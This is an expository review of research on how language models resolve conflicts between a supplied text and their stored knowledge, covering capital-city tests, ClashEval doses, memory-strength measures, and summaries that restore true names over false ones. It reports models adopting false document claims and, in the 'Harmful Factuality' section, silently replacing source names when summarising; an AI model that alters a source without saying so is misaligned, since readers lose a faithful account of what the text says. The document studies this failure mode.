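Small models may not have understood the text they seemed to follow. In another test, the researchers changed the prompt to state that the capital of Poland is *not* London. Pythia-160M still preferred the false capital 97% of the time, compared with 96% before the change, so it was probably just repeating a city it had seen. In Pythia-12B, the share fell from 51% to 9%.

Compared with base models of the same size, post-training lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and 5.0 in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 in the Ministral-3 versions trained to follow instructions. Some changes were much larger than these averages. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 in the instruction-trained Ministral-3-8B. All the models received plain text without chat formatting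 and could write only ten tokens, so the reasoning models had no room to reason. The results may not apply to how people normally use these models.

### Common and rare names

The 2026 study also retested whether models give stored answers more often for countries with common names. The researchers didn't have the training text of every model, so they estimated how common each name was from websites, Wikipedia and news. They counted a model as showing the effect if the rank correlation between a name's frequency and the country's share of stored answers was at least 0.3, and that share was at least 5 points higher for the most common tenth of names than for the rarest tenth.

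By this standard, 17 of the 31 models showed the effect, and seven more showed it weakly. In Pythia-12B, the share of stored capitals rose from 10.9% for the rarest tenth of countries to 74.5% for the most common tenth. Missing knowledge can explain only part of this rise. The share was still just 14.2% and 16.1% in the next two tenths, and a model that knows at least 85% of capitals must know more than a few of those in the rarest three tenths.

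The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model, which gave the stored capital for 11.4% of the rarest countries and 9.3% of the most common. It was also absent in both 14-billion-weight Qwen3 models. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare capitals firmly, so that frequency stops mattering. They also point out that their estimate may not match the text that Qwen3 learned from. For the post-trained Qwen3-14B there is a simpler possibility. It gave the stored capital less than 3% of the time in every group, which left almost no room for frequency to make a difference. (Tests of commercial models with famous and obscure facts come in the next section.)

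### "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B's near-zero rate depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried five ways of asking for the capital after the same false statement. When they used Yu and colleagues' question, Qwen3-14B preferred the stored capital 0.0% of the time. The rate was 71.0% when the model had to complete "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% when it had to complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1% with the question to 95.2% with "Of course".

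The study's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but the full results show 95. Wording had a large effect in every newer model family, but changed GPT-2's results by only 7 to 16 points. "Of course" may have its effect because people use it before things everyone knows, which makes a false answer an unlikely continuation. None of the five wordings includes an instruction about which source to use, so the comparison doesn't test instruction prompts. But the main results on size and frequency all come from the question wording, and a model that seems unaffected by its stored knowledge with that wording can depend on it almost completely with another.

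Changing the false statement also had large effects. Replacing the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of false answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Stating the false sentence twice raised the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, so repetition may explain some of the effect of Xie and colleagues' fluent passages.

Irrelevant text had less predictable effects. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. When they put the same text before the statement, the share was only 41%, even though one would expect a statement right before the question to have more influence. Outside the Pythia series, the plant text raised the share in some models but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in the base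 Ministral-3-3B.

### Longer documents

A real document can be hundreds of times longer than these prompts. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely more on stored knowledge as the text grows. For each of two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they chose 300 examples, using only people and works for which the model gave the same answer to several wordings of a question. They then placed a short passage, which either agreed with the model's answer or contradicted it, in increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

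The models did better when the passage agreed with their stored answers than when it contradicted them. This gap widened as the researchers added text, reaching 10 percentage points in Llama. The models also gave their stored answers more often in longer texts that contradicted those answers.

The contradicting passages were true, however. Asked about Wang Nan's occupation, Mistral answered that she was a table tennis player, while the passage described a speed skater of the same name. A model that gives its usual answer may be describing the more famous person. Longer text also makes a passage harder to find. A model that misses the passage will answer from stored knowledge, which is right when the passage agrees and wrong when it doesn't. The growing gap could therefore come from missed passages as well as from a stronger influence of stored knowledge.

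Fu and colleagues also tried STRING, a method that helps models use distant parts of a long text. With STRING, the models answered better when the text contained the answer. But when all the text was irrelevant, they more often took a wrong answer from it instead of giving the right one from memory.

The content of the added text may matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that neutral text does little harm to models' retrieval from long prompts, and that competing material causes most of the loss that grows with length. In a small example from the capital test, the researchers surrounded the false statement about one country with about 512 tokens of true statements about other countries' capitals. Pythia-1.4B then gave the false answer 7.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% when all the other statements came after it.

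## Altered figures and famous facts: the effect of the model's confidence

The experiments on capital cities used the frequency of a country's name to estimate roughly how well a model had learned the fact. Researchers can estimate this more directly from the model's own answers. They can ask a question without supplying a text and record the probability the model assigns to its answer, or ask it in several wordings and see whether the answer stays the same. They can then test whether a document has less effect on the model's most confident answers.

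### Doses, dates and names altered by degrees

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on six subjects. The drug doses came from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors; the news came from the Associated Press; and the dates, names, places and Olympic records came from Wikipedia. The researchers put each question to six models, first without a document and then with one that contained either the true answer or a false one.

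They also varied how false the answer was. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They altered names and places to three degrees, changing "Bob Green", for example, to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. These are its answers with five versions of the page:

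| Dose in the document | Multiple of the true figure | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the true figure, 30 mg, and one false figure, 45 mg, but kept its own answer of 20 mg against the two most extreme doses. Distance from 20 mg doesn't explain this by itself, because the model rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 than 45 is by both difference and ratio. Each "20 mg" in the table overrides the document but doesn't correct it, since the reference page gives 30 mg.

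Across all the questions, models adopted false values less often when the alteration was larger. But the size of an alteration is only a rough measure of how implausible the resulting figure is. *ClashEval* lists 49.45 seconds as the true Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would take an average speed of over 700 km/h. An altered time about ten times as long, just over eight minutes, was more believable than the listed one. GPT-4o adopted that time, but it also adopted an altered time of 19.6 seconds.

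The first four columns of figures below cover questions that a model had answered correctly without a document and was then asked again with a false one. The memorisation ratio is calculated from the first two columns. The last column covers questions for which the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong.

| Model | Adopted the false value | Kept its correct answer | Gave another answer | Memorisation ratio | Adopted a true value |
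|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 65% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 52% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 44% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 28% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 35% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 27% | 84.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, models adopt false content over 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so. All six models accepted true values much more often than false ones, possibly because the true documents contained nothing implausible, or because the models were less confident in the answers they had got wrong.

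Wu and colleagues count adopting a false value from the document as an error and rank Claude Opus first. If the task were to summarize the document, the ranking would be almost reversed, because Claude Opus overrode the document most often. In their standard prompt, they ask the model to answer the question using the retrieved text but don't forbid other knowledge, so either way of ranking the models is defensible.

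### Probability as a measure of confidence

To measure confidence, Wu and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the answer that a model gave without a document. This can be written as a single probability:

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i)\right)$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens of the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, then $p = \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

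The model took the document's answer less often as this probability rose. The researchers fitted straight lines with slopes between −0.10 and −0.45, depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, a rise in $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the share of answers taken from the document by 27 percentage points. The effect was strong for dates and weak for news.

A model can be confident in a wrong answer. GPT-4o's average probability was 0.88 on places and 0.50 on Olympic records, but it got 57.5% of the places right and 62.8% of the records. A model that keeps its most confident answers will therefore keep some that are wrong.

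Wu and colleagues used the probabilities to choose between the answers a model gave with and without the document. Choosing the more probable answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities, so the researchers also ranked each answer's probability among answers of the same kind and compared the ranks, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. The method improves factual accuracy by allowing more overrides of the document, but some of them are wrong. GPT-4o kept a wrong answer against a correct document 8.5% of the time, up from 2.1%.

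GPT-4 also followed the document less often with a loose prompt than with a strict one, and its use of the document fell more steeply as its confidence rose. The strict prompt told it that it "MUST absolutely strictly adhere" to the document and not rely on previous knowledge. The loose prompt asked it to consider the document but use reasonable judgment based on its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues show these results only in a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

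Adding four documents on similar subjects to one containing a false value also made the models less likely to adopt that value. GPT-4o's use of false values fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its use of true values fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus's use of false values fell only from 28.7% to 23.7%, while its use of true values fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### Consistency across seven wordings

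Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured confidence in a way that needs no access to probabilities. They had ChatGPT write seven paraphrases of each question, put them to a model without any document and grouped the answers that agreed. For one question about who sings "Mary Did You Know", Llama-2-7B gave Mark Lowry for most wordings and Brandy Clark for one. They define memory strength as

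$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{N_i}{7}\log\frac{N_i}{7}$$

where $m$ is the number of groups and $N_i$ is the number of answers in group $i$. If all seven answers agree, $S = 0$, the maximum. Six answers against one give −0.41, five against two give −0.60, and seven different answers give −1.95. The researchers' top band runs from −0.25 to 0, so a fact enters it only if all seven answers agree. The measure doesn't test whether the answer is true, and a model that gives the same wrong name seven times also scores 0.

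Each model was then given one sentence contradicting its answer, such as a statement that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 15 episodes when the model had answered 23. The false answer in the sentence never matched any of the seven earlier answers. The model chose between its old answer, the false one and "uncertain". On both PopQA and Natural Questions, all six models kept their old answers more often as memory strength rose.

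GPT-4 kept its answer on 50.0% of the Natural Questions items, which are mostly about well-known subjects, but on only 13.3% of the PopQA items. A model that rarely overrides the text on obscure facts may therefore still do so often on famous ones. The multiple-choice format may have raised both figures, because it put the model's old answer back into the prompt.

Memory strength explains differences between facts better than differences between models. Llama-3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six models but kept its answer on 26.4% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 3.1% for Llama-2-70B. Claude 3.5 kept its answer on 2.0%, which would give it an excellent memorisation ratio, but it followed the sentence on only 56.4% and chose "uncertain" on the other 41.6%.

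Li and colleagues also varied the opposing text. Xie and colleagues' fluent passages differed from swapped ones in coherence, repetition and detail, and this experiment separates repetition from detail. The table shows how often three of the models kept their old answers on Natural Questions.

| Opposing text | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 19.5% | 50.0% | 26.4% |
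| The same sentence three times | 22.1% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 9.6% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Three sentences with added detail | 13.3% | 39.9% | 11.5% |

The last row uses slightly fewer questions. Exact repetition greatly reduced override in GPT-4 but not in ChatGPT, while paraphrases reduced it in all three models. Added detail had a modest effect on GPT-4. A long document that states a fact once may therefore be easier to override than a short one that states it in three ways.

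The phrasing of a claim can also affect whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested them on 18 open models. They counted a claim as accepted only if the model then affirmed the false fact and denied the true one. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive forms, along with formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with children. The least persuasive included reports of someone's belief and counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France".

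Some of that resistance is correct reading, since a counterfactual isn't a claim that London is the capital. The larger models and the instruction-tuned ones tended to accept fewer claims. But the questions were about the world, so rejecting a user's false claim wasn't a failure at the task, though leaving the claim out of a summary would be.

### Famous facts and the model's previous answer

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* also used invented names as a control. Statements about real, familiar subjects shifted Pythia-6.9B's answers significantly less than statements about invented ones for 73 of 122 open questions and 61 of 122 yes-or-no questions. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real subjects.

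In the experiment with single false sentences, Jeripity Venkata also tested the effect of fame by dividing 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups according to their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. These ranged from 27 to 373 in the lowest group and from 2,893 to 492,490 in the highest.

In the simplest version, the model received the false statement and the question. In another, the conversation began with the question and the model's earlier answer, and the next message contained the words "New source disagrees", the false statement and the question again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time in the simplest version but 85.1% of the time in this one, and GPT-5.5's rate fell to 84.0%. The table shows how often each model followed the statement, by page views.

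| Model | Statement alone, lowest group | Statement alone, highest group | After own answer, lowest | After own answer, middle | After own answer, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
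| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

Fame made little difference to most models until they had given their own answer. After that, four of the five followed the statement 21 to 31 percentage points less often for the most famous subjects than for the least. Gemini barely changed. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts as 94.6%, but its results show that this is the rate for the least famous ones.)

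The paper also fits a regression to each model's results. Claude's coefficient for the logarithm of page views is −0.391, so a tenfold increase in views multiplies the odds of following the statement by about $10^{-0.391} \approx 0.41$. That would lower a rate of 95% to about 88%, and another tenfold increase would lower it to about 76%.

Part of this gradient may reflect whether the model had learned the fact. Without any statement, the models answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, and the regressions don't control for correctness. Many of the answers the models kept must have been wrong.

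Simply telling a model what it had said before was less effective. When a single message began with "You said" and the model's answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false statement 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. However, the other two-message results can't be attributed to the previous answer alone, because only that version included the words "New source disagrees", which could make a model more suspicious of the statement.

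*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was. In one version Gemma could see its own first answer, which gave it no new information about the city. In the other, they replaced that answer with "xx". When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if it couldn't.

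The researchers also gave Gemma a simpler task, picking the even one of two numbers. When they showed it a wrong answer as its own, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real one, so it wasn't just copying the earlier reply. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers to the latitude questions more often when those answers were visible than when they were hidden.

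Confidence mattered here as well. Suppose Gemma gives its first answer a probability $p$ of being right, and the adviser, who disagrees, is right with probability $a$. If the two are independent, the chance that the first answer is right becomes

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

which is above one half whenever $p > a$. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would therefore switch only when the adviser was more reliable than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched too readily:

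| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence above which keeping the answer is right | Confidence above which Gemma kept it more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When Gemma's confidence was below 0.77, it changed most of its answers after an adviser disagreed, even one with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing. The model was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was still in view. This suggests that asking a question before pasting in a document may make the model more likely to override the text than if the document came first.

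### "Only on document" and "your own knowledge"

Jeripity Venkata then used 100 of the questions to test two instructions. One told the model to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" and not to use any prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The document was the same false sentence in both cases.

With the first instruction, all five models followed the sentence 100% of the time. With the second, the rate was 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. (The 100% probably excludes answers that matched neither name, since the paper gives the rates by page views only as at least 91%.) Gemini had followed the text almost regardless of fame or its previous answer, so this result shows it could ignore a false statement when told to.

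When models had to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence less often for the most famous subjects than for the least famous. Claude's rate fell from 11.8% to zero, and Llama's from 55.9% to 27.3%. These differences don't measure only a model's confidence in what it knows, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little to give in place of the false one.

The paper calls the instruction the most powerful variable it tested, but most of the effect comes from asking for the model's own knowledge. With no instruction, four of the models already followed the sentence at least 96% of the time, so the "only" instruction could improve almost nothing. Llama followed it about 85% of the time, and there the instruction seems to have helped. The study didn't combine the "only" instruction with a previous answer from the model, the condition in which override was common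 enough for a prompt to reduce it noticeably.

The study has a single author, and its documents are one sentence long. A program scored the answers by searching for matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss short surnames. The questions are mostly about films, books and other creative works.

Another problem is that some replacements are absurd. Besides the Assyrian king named as Rand Paul's father, they include John Farrow, a film director who died decades before *Breaking Bad* began, as the show's director. Of the 60 statements that Llama had resisted when given them alone, most contradicted facts it knew. Leaving out all 60 shrinks Llama's difference between famous and obscure subjects by about half, but the difference remains significant. Random replacements make it hard to separate absurdity from fame, because a model that knows more about a subject can also recognise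 more impossible claims about it.

### Popularity or a tendency to change

A model may also be unsure of a fact because the fact has changed. Its training text may name several chief executives for one company but only one author for a novel. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (*DYNAMICQA*, 2024) tested whether a text overrides such facts more easily. They took questions from PopQA and counted how often editors had changed each fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They called facts with no edits static and those with more than one edit temporal. Three models with about 7 billion weights each then answered the questions using Wikipedia passages, either intact or with the answer swapped.

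| Model | Switched to the passage's answer, static | Switched, temporal | Repeated own answer, static | Repeated, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

These models used the passage less often for temporal facts than for static ones, though one might expect a passage to displace a model's answer more easily when the fact can change. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer 17 points less often for temporal facts but repeated its own answer only 3 points more often, so most of the difference came from other answers, not from override. The models also answered few of the questions correctly without a passage. Llama 2 got 13.1% of the static questions and 10.4% of the temporal ones right.

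Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the number of edits predicts resistance better than popularity does. In their regressions, which put the predictors on a common scale, the coefficient for edits in Llama 2 was −0.08, compared with −0.05 for the popularity of the answer. The coefficients in Qwen2 were closer, at −0.07 for edits and −0.06 for popularity. In Mistral, popularity had the coefficient larger in size, at −0.06 compared with −0.05 for edits. Together, the predictors explained only 12% to 20% of the variation.

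Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers on that study, describes changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign of resistance across models in a keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. The Mistral result makes "most consistent" hard to defend, and the keynote restates the 2024 finding without a new test.

Jeripity Venkata's 2026 study reached the opposite conclusion. When the regression included both page views and Wikidata edits, page views strongly predicted resistance (a coefficient of −0.92) and edits did not (+0.02). The paper suggests that the 2024 study used less stable facts, but this is doubtful because both studies took these facts from PopQA. More likely, the results differ because the 2026 study counted edits to the subject's whole entry, so any change to Rand Paul's entry counted even when the question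 was about who his father is. This count, which the paper acknowledges is a problem, doesn't really measure how often the fact itself had changed.

A third experiment found that changeable facts are easier to override. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) classified some types of fact as fixed, such as a person's birthplace, and others as changeable, such as a footballer's club. The researchers tested each model only on facts it had answered correctly with high confidence, asking it to "imagine" a different answer and complete a sentence accordingly. Llama 2 gave the new answer for 72.5% of changeable facts and 56.6% of fixed facts that have only one correct answer. Four of the six models gave the new answer more often for changeable facts than for any kind of fixed fact, and the pattern held for well-known subjects.

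The models were also less confident about changeable facts to begin with, which may be why their answers on those facts were easier to change. But the prompt was to imagine a change, and it's easier to imagine a footballer at a new club than a person with a new birthplace, so the result may not carry over to a document that states the new fact.

*Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examines both 2024 studies and points to a flaw in using edit counts. *DYNAMICQA* has the same kinds of fact, such as capitals, in both its static and temporal groups, and many of the facts it labels temporal never changed. Editors can alter a database entry just to fix a mistake or tidy its format, so the edit count may measure how much attention a fact receives, or how messy its entry is, as well as how often the fact itself has changed.

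The evidence for popularity is more consistent, at least in models that have already given an answer. It is still unclear whether changeability has any additional effect. Settling this would require facts with known dates of change, matched for popularity, and a check that each model knew the old answer.

Any such test would also need realistic documents. Augenstein reports that experiments with artificial conflicts exaggerate how often models resist the passages that search systems actually retrieve. Models used these real passages more when the language was direct and assertive, as on fact-checking sites, while references to outside sources made little difference. Models also used long passages less faithfully than short ones.

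## Summaries that correct their source

Most of the experiments so far used direct questions, so the model had to choose between the text's answer and its own. When it writes a summary, the model also decides what to mention. It can repeat a false name from the text, replace it with the true one, give both, or leave it out.

Summarising systems drew on stored knowledge before chat assistants became common. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined BART, a language model fine-tuned to write short summaries of BBC news stories. About 30% of the names and other entities in its summaries did not appear in the story, and half of these additions were true. Much of the added knowledge seems to have come from the fine-tuning data. In Longpre and colleagues' question-answering tests, most of the knowledge that overrode the text had also come from fine-tuning data.

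Summaries can also contradict their source instead of only filling gaps in it. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country, but left the stated nationality alone. When the new name was Asian, 27.1% of BART's summaries gave the nationality the name suggested, compared with 4.6% for PEGASUS, a similar system that copies longer stretches of its source. In one example, an article describes Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, and BART's summary calls Lee South Korean. The model's stored knowledge here supports only a guess based on the name, so the summary is wrong as well as unfaithful to the article.

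*Bias in News Summarization* (2023), a study of gender bias, changed the first names in news articles and found that models sometimes wrote the original name "in spite of the input". The study kept the surnames, which may have revealed the original names.

In *Harmful Factuality*, the paper with the Confucius example, Li and colleagues set out to measure this kind of correction.

### False names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts

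Li and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 texts from a Wikipedia collection with people, places and other entities already marked. They made the entities false in two ways.

The first way uses BERT, an older Google language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers took an entity's embedding $v$ and added random noise to it:

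$$\hat{v} = v + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of random numbers and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise. The researchers then replaced the entity with the word in BERT's vocabulary whose embedding was closest in direction to $\hat{v}$. In the paper's illustration, "Einstein" might become "Bohr" at the standard setting of $\alpha = 0.1$ and "Neumann" at 0.3. For a name of several words, they averaged the embeddings and replaced the whole name with a single vocabulary item.

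The second way was to ask a language model such as GPT-4o for a substitute of the same type and of similar length and capitalisation, but not a synonym. The example they gave the model replaced "Albert Einstein" with "Isaac Newton".

Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then worked from the altered texts. Five were OpenAI's: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning models o1 and o4-mini. The other three were Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. For the first task, the prompt was just "Summarize the given text". For the second, it asked the models to rephrase the text and preserve its meaning. The third task was to answer questions.

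For the first two tasks, a program searched each output and recorded whether it contained only the true name, only the false one, both or neither. The paper counts an output with only the true name as harmful factuality. Because the program only matched strings, it could count a change such as "Chinese" to "from China" as an omission.

### Omitted names and restored names

These are the results for summaries of texts with noisy replacements. The last column is a recalculation from the paper's figures, explained below.

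| Model | True name only | False name only | Both | Neither | True name only, as a share of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 10.57% | 1.36% | 82.19% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 10.66% | 0.65% | 83.34% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 11.42% | 0.52% | 85.25% | 19% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 11.03% | 0.84% | 84.24% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 10.01% | 0.93% | 81.41% | 41% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.78% | 17.95% | 1.10% | 76.17% | 20% |
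| Llama, 3 billion | 2.84% | 17.51% | 0.77% | 78.88% | 13% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1.88% | 29.70% | 0.91% | 67.51% | 6% |

The paper reports the first column as the rate of harmful factuality, and on that measure the problem looks small. But the OpenAI models left out more than 80% of the altered entities, as one would expect of a summary, and a model can't correct a name that it never mentions. The more useful question for a reader is how often a name that does appear is the model's own. This is

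$$\frac{\text{true name only}}{\text{true name only} + \text{false name only} + \text{both}}$$

For GPT-4.1 the rate is $5.88 / 17.81$, or about 33%, meaning the model restored the true name for about one in three of the entities it mentioned. The recalculation also makes models easier to compare. The 1-billion-weight Llama left out far fewer names than the others, so it had more chances to correct them, but it still corrected them least.

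The paper's significance tests show roughly how many names lie behind these percentages. For two groups of $n$ names each, with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average rate $\bar{p}$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{n\,(p_1 - p_2)^2}{2\,\bar{p}\,(1 - \bar{p})}$$

The test statistic for GPT-4o against GPT-4o-mini is 206.01, which implies that $n$ is about 25,000, or 25 names per text. With that many names, even the half-point difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is significant ($p = 0.0099$). But the test assumes that all names are independent, even those from the same article and summary, so small differences between models are less certain than it suggests.

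An article with twenty-five false names is also very strange. A student's essay that someone wants summarized is more likely to contain one or two errors, and these results don't directly show how often a model would correct those.

### Model size and reasoning

Larger models corrected more. The recalculated share rises from 6% to 13% to 20% across the three Llama models, and it is much higher for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues suggest that models with more world knowledge are more likely to make corrections nobody asked for.

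That may be true, but as with Longpre and colleagues' T5 results, the larger models may simply have known more of the original names. For these two tasks, the researchers didn't first test which of the original facts each model could state.

The trend also depends on how the researchers replaced the real names with false ones. The next table gives the recalculated share for both tasks and both kinds of replacement.

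| Model | Summary, noisy | Summary, model-written | Rephrasing, noisy | Rephrasing, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| o1 | 25% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 20% | 6% | 14% | 5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 13% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

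With model-written replacements, the difference between the smallest and largest Llama almost disappears. If knowledge of the true names fully explained the difference, the larger model should have kept more of its lead, since the original names were the same in both versions.

The results for o4-mini contradict the paper's further claim that reasoning models are more robust against this error. When summarising, o4-mini restored true names more often than any other model, by either measure and with either kind of replacement. The claim fits o1 better, since it corrected less than GPT-4o in noisy texts and hardly ever when rephrasing. Two models that differ this much don't support a general rule about reasoning. Zahraei and colleagues also found that asking some larger models to reason first made their summaries of disputed claims less faithful.

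In summaries, OpenAI's models repeated the false name less often than the Llama models did. In rephrasing, every OpenAI model except o1 repeated it more often than every Llama model did, which contradicts the paper's further claim that OpenAI's models repeat it less often in all the tasks. When rephrasing texts with noisy replacements, for example, GPT-4.1 repeated 53.65% of the false names and the 8-billion-weight Llama repeated 32.62%.

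All eight models corrected a smaller share of the names they mentioned when they rephrased than when they summarised. This may be because only the rephrasing prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning. It may also be because a summary keeps an article's main subjects, which the model probably knows best, while a rephrasing should also keep the minor ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

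### Noise, plausible names and typing errors

Li and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 to make the replacements more distant, but this had no significant effect on the correction rate in any of the three models they tested. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 5.88% to 6.25% ($p = 0.09$), GPT-4o's from 5.35% to 5.38% ($p = 0.91$) and GPT-4o-mini's from 2.81% to 2.93% ($p = 0.44$). The paper's conclusion still lists the degree of alteration among the significant influences.

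When only the names mentioned are counted, GPT-4.1's share of restored names rises from 33% to 38%, GPT-4o's from 32% to 35% and GPT-4o-mini's from 19% to 22%, because the models restored about as many names as before but repeated fewer of the false ones. Stronger noise may therefore have made the false names less usable without making the models produce the true ones more often.

The kind of replacement made a much larger difference. When summarising, every model corrected noisy replacements more often than model-written ones. GPT-4o corrected 32% of the noisy replacements and 10% of the model-written ones. This fits the earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that models more readily follow a false text when it is coherent. "Isaac Newton" is a full name of the right kind and reads normally in a sentence about a physicist, whereas a single word in place of a three-word title often doesn't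 fit the sentence.

Some noisy replacements may have looked like slips rather than claims. Models often answer correctly when their input contains typing errors, and *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) takes this as a sign that they can recover the word the writer meant. A model that restores the true name may therefore be repairing the text, as a human editor might, rather than disagreeing with it. The harm to the reader is the same if the odd word was what the source said, but the cause is different, so the noisy results are a poor guide to how often models overrule a clear, well-written error.

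The model-written replacements are closer to the errors people make. The recalculated share for summaries with these replacements ranges from 5% to 14%, which is still high enough to matter in a legal or medical file.

### Names at the start of a text

Li and colleagues then altered names in only one part of each text: the first quarter, the middle half or the last quarter. In GPT-4o's summaries of noisy texts, the rate of harmful factuality was 11.81% when the altered names were in the first quarter, 2.35% when they were in the middle half and 0.97% when they were in the last quarter. They conclude that models are considerably more likely to correct names that appear early.

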